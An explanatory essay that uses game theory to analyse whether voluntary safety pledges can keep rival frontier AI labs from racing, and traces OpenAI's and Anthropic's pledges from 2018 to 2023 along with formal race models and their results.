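# Voluntary safety pledges as a way for rival AI labs to coordinate

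## How a shared promise could slow a race between AI labs

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law or contract requires a company to make or keep. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, have made many such pledges, for instance to test models for dangerous abilities before release or to guard them against theft. The best known are the commitments that leading American labs gave the White House in 2023. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have defended such pledges by arguing that safety measures put a lab at a competitive disadvantage if it acts alone, but less so if its rivals promise the same.

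The argument rests on the fear of a safety race, in which each lab cuts testing, security or waiting time because it expects its rivals to do so. All the labs might dislike where such a race leads and still take part. It is less clear that promises can stop the race, since a promise is easy to make and a lab may gain by breaking one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes fairly exactly when promises help.

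### What care costs a lab

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), say that a responsible developer tests a system's safety and security while building it, studies the likely social effects before release, and is prepared to delay the release or drop the project. This work takes money and staff, but the lost time may matter more. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who then find it awkward to switch, and it can get scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. An extra month of testing puts some of these advantages at risk.

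Security also takes time. Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where it also warned investors that safety measures may slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

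It is hard to measure how quickly customers leave a lab that falls behind, but Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 provides limited evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company's growth slowed to 45 percent over three months, after a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. He did not give safety work as the cause, and the season may have contributed. Still, customers would presumably react the same way to a lab that fell behind because of testing. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company with commitments of that size needs investors who believe in its growth.

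On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale, Anthropic says it has a duty to balance those investors' financial interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A lab that no longer has the best model may also lose staff, because researchers who want to work on the best model have a reason to leave. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, lists the loss of key employees among the risks that Anthropic reported, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the ever-growing pay packages that labs use to compete for talent.

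Taking care can also benefit a lab commercially, since unsafe products bring lawsuits and lost sales, and late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first in AI may bring little or no advantage. They argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the consequences when a drug does harm. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Labs would therefore like to take more care than is commercially worthwhile, and pledges are meant to support that additional care.

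### One round

Suppose two labs, A and B, are each close to finishing a new model. Each must decide whether to be careful (finish the tests, secure the model, release late) or to hurry, before learning what the other chose. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Lab A's first in each pair.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A hurries** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

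If lab B is careful, lab A gets a payoff of 5 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs T, R, P and S. T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R is the reward for cooperating together (3), P is the punishment when both defect (1), and S is the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0). Any payoffs create the dilemma as long as T > R > P > S.

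A could announce, before the choice, that it will be careful. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it and faces no penalty if it proves false. Cheap talk can still be credible. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a job that did not suit her ability. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true.

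A's announcement fails both tests. If B believes it and is careful, A does better by hurrying. A also wants B to be careful whatever A itself intends, since B's care raises A's payoff from 1 to 5 if A hurries and from 0 to 3 if it does not. Even if B were certain that A would be careful, B would still do better by hurrying. In a single round, then, a promise alone does not change either lab's best choice.

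A natural fix is a conditional commitment, a promise to act only if named others verifiably do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as saying that the company will let in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff) on its own, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Such a condition protects a lab from the payoff of 0 but does not remove the temptation of the payoff of 5. If B goes first and proves that it has been careful, A can still break its word and hurry. The commitment therefore also needs a way to make A keep its promise, such as a penalty, or dividing the bargain into many small steps so that whoever cheats on one step loses the rest.

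### Many rounds, and the time it takes to notice

Labs release models repeatedly, which can give them a reason to cooperate. John Nash recognized the importance of repetition in the early 1950s, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation showed him the results of an experiment in which two colleagues had played the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Nash observed that if the players do not know which round will be the last, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, a strategy now called GRIM. If both players follow it and care enough about later rounds, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching strategies.

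Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives the next round relative to the present one. According to Nash's comments, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this weight can represent an interest rate or a fixed chance that the game continues. A lab that keeps the promise forever expects a total payoff of 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d).

Suppose instead that it secretly hurries, that its rival needs k rounds to notice, and that cooperation then ends for good. The cheat collects 5 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every round after them, which comes to (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 is no less than 5 − 4d^k, or

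d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the rival notices a breach after one round, d has to be at least 0.5. If it takes four rounds, d has to be at least about 0.84. If d is only the chance that the race continues for another round, 0.5 means the labs expect the race to last two rounds in total, and 0.84 means they expect it to last a little over six. So if each round lasts three months and a breach stays hidden for a year, promises are worth keeping only if the labs expect to compete on similar terms for at least another year and a half or so.

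The payoff for hurrying alone also matters. The right-hand column below raises it from 5 to 9, which might suit a race in which a short lead brings a very large prize.

| Rounds before the rival notices (k) | Smallest d if a lone hurrier gets 5 | Smallest d if a lone hurrier gets 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Vague wording weakens a promise by lengthening k. If a lab promises to publish the results of a named test on the day a model comes out, a rival knows within a day whether the lab has broken its promise. If the lab promises only to test models thoroughly, the rival must first find out what the lab did and then argue about whether it was thorough, and the lab can keep hurrying in the meantime. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no bright line between keeping and breaking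 it that other companies could respond to. Vagueness also makes innocent conduct look suspicious. Two labs that both follow GRIM would end their cooperation for good over a single misunderstanding. Sensible labs will therefore give each other the benefit of the doubt, but a lab that really is cheating gains from every round the others wait.

Secrecy makes a broken promise take longer to detect, even when the promise is worded precisely. For example, a lab may promise a specific level of protection for its model weights, but its rivals may have no way to check whether it provides that protection.

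The prospect of an early end affects d. If the labs expect that one of them will soon build a system so far ahead that the others can never catch up, there may be no later rounds in which to punish anybody. Askell and colleagues remark that very fast progress could make AI development more like a game played once. Pledges are more promising in a perpetual race, where companies keep taking turns in the lead. Expecting the race to end soon weakens a pledge even if the expectation is wrong, because a lab that thinks the race will be over in a year has little to fear from retaliation in two.

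### If the labs would rather be careful together

Much of the argument so far depends on the 5 in the table, which is right only if a lab most prefers to hurry while its rival takes care. Some labs may not have that preference. A serious accident at one company could bring heavy regulation on all of them, and the people who run a lab may not want to build something dangerous if they can avoid it without losing. For such labs, the payoffs might look like this.

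| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A hurries** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. A close relative is the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. There are now two equilibria, one in which both sides are careful and one in which both hurry. In either case, neither side wants to change alone.

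A lab's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other lab. If A believes B will be careful with probability p, being careful gives A an average payoff of 4p, and hurrying gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore at least as good as hurrying when p is 2/3 or more. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because hurrying is better there even when A is certain that B will be careful (p = 1).

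A promise may raise p from below two-thirds to above it. The threshold can also change. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation: trust, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. If customers or governments reward care enough to raise the lone careful lab's payoff from 0 to 1, the required p drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and a promise that was not quite believable enough before may now suffice.

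The economist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would do even this much. In the assurance game, A's promise to be careful is self-committing, since A will want to keep it if it expects B to believe it. But the promise is not self-signalling. If A secretly plans to hurry, it gets 3 if B is careful and only 2 if B hurries, so it would make the promise either way, and B learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin, who set out this objection for a stag hunt with slightly different numbers, see its force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. Their disagreement with Aumann matters for AI because labs with little evidence about each other's testing have to rely mostly on what they tell each other. Aumann's point seems strongest for a lab whose preferences its rivals do not know. If B already thinks A has the payoffs in the table, it only needs to hear that A expects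 cooperation. But if B suspects that A would really take the 5, the promise gives it no reassurance, because an A with that preference would make the same promise.

Coordination is harder with more labs. If one rival rushing is enough to spoil the result for the careful labs, a lab with four rivals needs to believe that all four will be careful. If it thinks each is 90 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others, the chance that all four will be is about 66 percent, just short of the two-thirds the lab requires.

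### Which game the labs are in

Much of the dispute over pledges is about which of these tables describes the labs. Axios took the familiar view in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in the summer of 2026, when employees of several labs were calling for a slowdown that they thought no lab could risk alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, a pledge to run certain tests might hold where a pledge to slow down would fail.

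*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both develop unsafely earn more per round than two who both develop safely, as long as nothing goes wrong. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, and nobody in one wants a pledge, even one that everybody would keep. The game becomes a dilemma only because danger builds up over the whole race. With the game's numbers, the safe pair comes out ahead once the accumulated risk passes roughly 13 percent. So if two executives agree about the market but one puts the risk of disaster at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, only the second has a reason to want a pledge.

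Askell and colleagues point out that repetition blurs the line between the dilemma and the assurance game. In the earlier example, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, breaches are noticed after one round, and d is 0.8. If each lab chooses once and for all between GRIM and always hurrying, two labs that follow GRIM total 15 each. A lab that always hurries against GRIM totals 9 and its victim 4, while two that always hurry get 5 each. This is an assurance game, and GRIM is the better choice even if the chance that the rival follows it too is only slightly above one in seven. But if the rival takes four rounds to notice a breach, always hurrying earns about 16.8 against GRIM, which is more than 15, so the game becomes a dilemma again. The slower detection alone causes this change, since the payoffs in each round are the same.

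### Four questions for any pledge

The promise has to be definite enough that an informed outsider who saw everything the lab did could tell whether the lab kept it. Otherwise, k has no clear end.

A lab can secretly break even a clearly defined promise, so the important factor is how long competitors take to learn of the breach, whether from a publication, an inspector, a leak or an accident.

In the repeated game, the only penalty for breaking the pledge is that the other lab starts to hurry too, which the pledge was supposed to prevent and which harms the public too. A penalty from outside would be better. If fines or lost business reduced the lone hurrier's payoff by 2 or more, it would fall from 5 to 3 or less, removing the temptation to hurry even in a single round.

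A shared promise between rival labs may raise antitrust problems. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the trigger strategy with two firms, one of which proposes that both cut their output, each holding back as long as the other does. This arrangement raises prices for customers, and antitrust law discourages competitors from even discussing prices together. An agreement between two labs to hold back their models until both have finished testing has the same structure. The labs may have a far better reason for it, but the definite terms, mutual inspection and penalties that would make them keep the agreement are also the features of a working cartel.

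## The argument as OpenAI staff and Anthropic made it, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI was still a non-profit research organisation when it published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In the charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

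### What the assist clause leaves open

This promise, the assist clause, could slow a race by reassuring the leading lab. A leader with a rival close behind may skip tests for fear that the rival will overtake it. If the rival has promised to drop out, the leader has time to finish them, and it does not have to promise anything in return.

OpenAI had some reason to keep such a promise. It wrote in the charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the goal, and a lab that believed this would want to help a careful leader. But it also wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A lab that holds both views can easily persuade itself that it is not yet time to step aside.

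OpenAI could keep competing without breaking the wording of its pledge. It did not say who decides whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, so it could always judge the leading project not careful enough. The pledge also depends on a forecast, which the two labs could disagree about. If OpenAI's staff put a rival's chance of success within two years at 40 percent and the rival's staff put it at 60 percent, the clause would apply only on the rival's estimate. OpenAI would also need to know how much progress the rival had made, which the rival may want to keep secret. And if two labs were level, each could claim to be ahead.

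It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do once the clause applied. To stop competing might mean ending a training run or withdrawing products from sale. Assistance might mean lending researchers, handing over computing power or sharing model weights. The rival would have to agree to the terms, and antitrust lawyers might object to them. An outsider could therefore recognise only a blatant breach, such as if OpenAI announced that a careful rival was about to succeed and then kept competing.

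OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, alongside its cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give it the right incentives. The cap limits what investors can collect, but the clause requires nothing of OpenAI until OpenAI itself decides that the condition is met.

It is now unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement of how the company will operate, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not say he was withdrawing the clause, and it was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. He also wrote that he expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.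 A rival could not rely on that forecast as it might have relied on a promise.

### Safety as a collective action problem

In 2019, Askell and colleagues cited the assist clause as a step a lab might take to avoid a harmful race, and gave the general argument for it. They describe careless racing as a collective action problem, which they define more loosely than a prisoner's dilemma. As in a prisoner's dilemma, all the companies would be better off cooperating, but defecting only has to seem best to each company given what it expects the others to do. Their argument therefore also covers an assurance game in which the players distrust each other.

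In their account, when every company cuts its safety work to move faster, each ends up in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

The argument depends on companies wanting more safety than competition allows. Askell and colleagues believe that many do, because the people who run and staff AI companies care how their products affect others. But they mostly analyse companies as purely profit-driven, as a worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can make them so.

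They also had to explain why the public should welcome cooperation between competitors. A price war is a collective action problem too, and customers benefit when companies fail to solve it. Careless racing differs because much of the harm falls on people outside the market, and because the companies themselves dislike the result. Askell and colleagues add that labs can cooperate on safety and still compete in research and products. This claim is most plausible for safety work that takes little time. If a test takes three months, labs that agree to run it are also partly agreeing on when to release.

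The five factors that they think favour cooperation (trust, and the four payoffs in the table) depend on the state of the race. When the leading labs are close together, each is more tempted to hurry and has more reason to expect the others to do so. Differing views of the danger also make cooperation harder. A lab that thinks a system is harmless sees little reason not to rush it out. A more worried lab knows this, expects the other not to match its restraint, and may rush as well, even though it is still worried. Trust can also reinforce itself, because a lab that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back.

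Askell and colleagues make four proposals:

- Correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that labs can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. Labs also need to know that their rivals share their concerns, and joint statements of principle can help with this.
- Work together on research that many labs could use, such as shared benchmarks, data sets for safety work and defences against fake media. Joint projects also show each lab what the others are working on.
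- Open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, for example by explaining release decisions, admitting visitors to the lab or paying people who find faults. Labs can do this in small steps.
- Reward careful labs and penalise careless ones, through public praise and criticism, money, law, or early access to the newest computing hardware.

Askell and colleagues rely little on promises alone. They concede that the joint statements signed by 2019 were still abstract, and most of their proposals would help a lab believe a rival's promise or make the promise easier to keep. They also note that a company may defect unintentionally, because it did not foresee the consequences of spending so little on safety. Such a lab could sign a pledge in good faith and break it without noticing.

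### OpenAI's statements of 2023

By March 2023 OpenAI had a leading model to release. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the term "acceleration risk" for the dangers of racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and a faster arrival of powerful AI. The report quoted the assist clause in a footnote and gave acceleration risk as one reason OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and gradual improvement before the launch.

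OpenAI then tried to measure the risk. It recruited forecasters with good track records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the launch might affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that publicity quieter than the earlier GPT-3's would too. OpenAI doubted that quiet publicity would help much when a model has striking new abilities that anyone can try. It released GPT-4 without the further delay and described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing good uses and learning from what happened.

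The forecast is a small example of the problem that Askell and colleagues describe. If waiting another six months would have slowed the race, everyone worried about the race would have benefited, but only OpenAI would have lost by the delay. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for going ahead, and it called its forecasting method experimental. A lab in that position would still have lost less by waiting if its rivals had agreed to wait too.

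Two months later, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an agreement of that sort in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They called for some coordination among the leading developers of superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than even AGI. They wrote that governments could set up a joint project, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. They thought that stopping development altogether would be very hard, because more and more groups were building such systems at falling cost, and a ban would require something like global surveillance.

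Unlike the assist clause, a common limit doesn't require anyone to decide which lab deserves to win. But the labs would have to agree on how to measure capability and on whom the limit restrains. Suppose the leader scores 100, its rival scores 80, and the limit is 50 percent growth a year. If the limit applies only to the best model in the world, both labs may reach 150 within the year, the rival by growing 87.5 percent. The leader could then lose its whole lead by complying. If the limit applies to each lab separately, the rival can reach only 120 and has promised to stay behind. The leader has reason to refuse the first version and the rival the second, even if both would like a slower race. OpenAI did not say which version it had in mind.

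### Anthropic's plan and the commitments of July 2023

Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off races in which corporations or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It said it might prefer this progress to take centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected.

Anthropic chose to take part in frontier development. It argued that some dangers appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them, so researchers who stay far behind the frontier cannot study the most important problems. It admitted that this kind of safety research might speed up the release of dangerous systems. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it widely. It began to release Claude once the gap between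 Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Waiting may have avoided speeding up the race for a time, but it did not keep other labs from advancing.

Anthropic also planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Its later scaling policy grew out of this idea. Rivals would detect a breach sooner if outsiders could read and check the commitments. However, Anthropic did not say that it expected rivals to make similar commitments. Matuschak criticised this omission in *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the essay, and asked whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why they should.

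In July 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic joined a common set of commitments announced by the White House. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, lists seven signatories, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the company's *Moving AI governance forward* that policymakers were considering new laws for highly capable AI and that the commitments added "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion. She did not mention a race. In the agreed text, the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same matters came into force. No company made its commitments conditional on the other six keeping theirs.

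### Reciprocity, example and rehearsal for law

A promise by one lab might change what another does in three ways, which the labs often don't distinguish in their statements. The other lab may do the same in return (reciprocity). It may copy a practice that has proved attractive (example). Or the promise may make it easier to introduce a law that binds both (rehearsal).

Like cooperation in the repeated game, reciprocity ("I will if you will") needs clear wording, quick detection and a believable threat to stop cooperating. Askell and colleagues' case rests largely on reciprocity, but the companies seldom wrote it into their promises. Of the proposals from 2018 to 2023, only the agreed limit on growth is reciprocal in form. OpenAI offered to assist a leading project that had promised it nothing, and Anthropic planned its safety thresholds alone. Rivals can still respond to a one-sided promise,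 but they lose nothing if they don't.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives the fullest account of leading by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He defines it as showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a practice it is known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

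This partly answers Matuschak, though Amodei has a stake in the conclusion and does not name the practices or the companies. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. Leading by example works only if candidates or customers can see the practice, care about it, and have somewhere else to go. These conditions seem likelier to hold for a published policy than for the security of model weights, which few job candidates can inspect. Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for a lab in the lead, and that a lab which stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

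If setting an example works as he describes, labs may not need a shared pledge, since a practice that wins staff and customers is worth adopting without one. That depends on how much those staff and customers are worth. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that when one lab is careful and the other hurries, staff and customers worth r move to the careful one. The careful lab then gets r instead of 0, and the hurrying lab gets 5 − r instead of 5. Nobody moves if both labs behave alike.

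| Value of those who move (r) | Lone careful lab gets | Lone hurrying lab gets | Outcome of a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Both hurry |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.2 | Both hurry |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | One is careful, the other hurries |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Both are careful |

When r is above 2, the objection is right and a pledge adds nothing. When r is between 1 and 2, one lab can stay careful, but its example does not lead its rival to do the same. When r is below 1, both labs still hurry if they play only once, but a pledge between them becomes easier to keep. With r at 0.8 and breaches noticed after one round, the weight d that a lab must give to the next round drops from 0.5 to about 0.38. Example can therefore be enough without a pledge when care is popular and sets a lab back little. Long delays before release probably don't meet these conditions, because many of the same candidates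 want to work on the best model.

A shared pledge can also make it easier or harder for a lab to lead by example. Job candidates can compare the labs if all of them promise to publish the same test results, but a careful lab finds it harder to stand out when every lab has signed the same vague text.

Voluntary pledges can also serve as preparation for law. In May 2023 OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily begin with parts of what an international agency might one day require, and that countries then adopt them. Amodei similarly describes Anthropic's latest voluntary steps as a start on following the legislation he recommends. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposed a starting point for common safety standards. A company that has run a test for a year can tell lawmakers what it costs and whether it works. The eventual law would also bind labs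 that never made a pledge and do not mind losing a few job candidates.

A pledged practice can become law only if it is specific enough to write into a statute and a legislature acts. A pledge may make legislation less likely, since lawmakers may feel less urgency if companies seem to be handling the problem. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government regulation.

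The prospect of a law can also weaken reciprocity before the law arrives. Suppose a lab gives the next round a weight of 0.6, above the 0.5 needed to sustain the pledge in the original game if breaches come to light after one round. Now add a one-in-four chance in each round that a law arrives and makes both labs careful from then on. The rival can punish a breach only until the law arrives, so the effective weight falls to 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. This is below 0.5, so the lab does better by hurrying before the law arrives. Lawmakers could restore some of the deterrent by announcing that labs that broke their pledges will face closer inspection under the law.

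## What models of races and experiments with promises show

In the two-lab tables, care is a yes-or-no choice and the labs are equally able. Researchers have built other models in which labs differ in ability, choose how much risk to run, or watch each other's progress. Other researchers have paid people to play similar games to see whether promises change how they play.

### Why a close race is dangerous

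*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

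Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ describes how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, dropping precautions does little to help a team catch up.

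In the first case, with e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams both choose safety s, and neither knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning is worth s, so this raises its expected payoff by sε/2. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 1, so both teams take full precautions.

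If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses safety x/2. A weaker team takes more risk because its precautions matter only if it wins, and it does not expect to win. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The weaker team would take almost any risk to win, so the leader has to cut its safety until the weaker team could not win even without precautions.

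Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own, the winner chooses 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If both are public, the winner chooses 0.3 and the risk is 70 percent. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5, the risk is 5 percent when they are private and zero when they are public. Learning the rival's capability therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks for two teams:

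| Weight of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent.

A lab usually knows more about its own models than its rivals do, so a transparency pledge would mostly move labs from the fourth column to the fifth. This raises the risk in the first two rows but lowers it in the last. It also matters whether labs disclose their capability, by publishing benchmark scores, or their safety, by publishing testing records. In the model, each team chooses its safety once and can't respond to a rival's choice. The model therefore gives a reason for caution about publishing scores, but no reason to hide testing records,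 which rivals need to check a pledge.

A pledge could also lower enmity. In the first two rows, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 33 to 19 percent when capabilities are private, even though no team has promised a particular level of safety. OpenAI's assist clause expressed low enmity in this sense, since OpenAI said it would count another careful lab's success as fulfilling its own mission.

### When rivals can watch and respond

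In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Once the more advanced of the firms' two systems gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

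If the danger is low, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither would keep a promise to pace. If the danger is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and whose rival then keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the danger is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing in all circumstances is not. A promise is most useful at intermediate danger because, as in the assurance game, it only has to change what each firm expects the other to do.

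These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new systems stay hidden until release. At intermediate danger, these firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before rivals see a new system is short enough, for the same reason that slow detection undermined the promise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the growth and discount rates from their example and a constant hazard, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. They suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay.

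Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm worries that its rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection may at first make it harder to stop. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait, but if both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before stopping at once is worthwhile again. This is a weakness of conditional commitments that require the other side to go first. Labs could reduce it by agreeing on a date to stop or by slowing down in small matching steps.

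Publishing a safety finding may also speed up a rival. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a lab that finds a dangerous capability in its model and can publish verified evidence of it. The warning helps outsiders protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But advanced models are more likely to have dangerous capabilities, so a rival may conclude that the lab is ahead and start its next training run sooner. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

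Suppose a government or foundation rewards labs for publishing warnings. Ding shows that, over a range of rewards, doubling a lab's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. If the lab's only benefit from a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk overall, because the lab would otherwise keep quiet. That reduction is no longer assured if the lab has pledged to publish every dangerous finding. In the cases where voluntary warnings sometimes provoke the rival, it would now speed up after every one. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make the rival less likely to respond to each public one.

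### Adding a penalty

In the models so far, the only consequence a lab faces for breaking a promise is its rival's response. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population tend to copy whoever is doing well and don't have to work out their best strategy. The modellers then calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

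The players race in pairs for a large prize. A safe player moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at speed 1.5, but an unsafe player has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything. The prize is so large that the income and costs along the way hardly matter. Two safe players share the prize, so each earns 0.5 (in units of the prize, adjusted for how long the race takes). Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast, so each earns 0.75(1 − p). The safe pair is better off if p is above a third.

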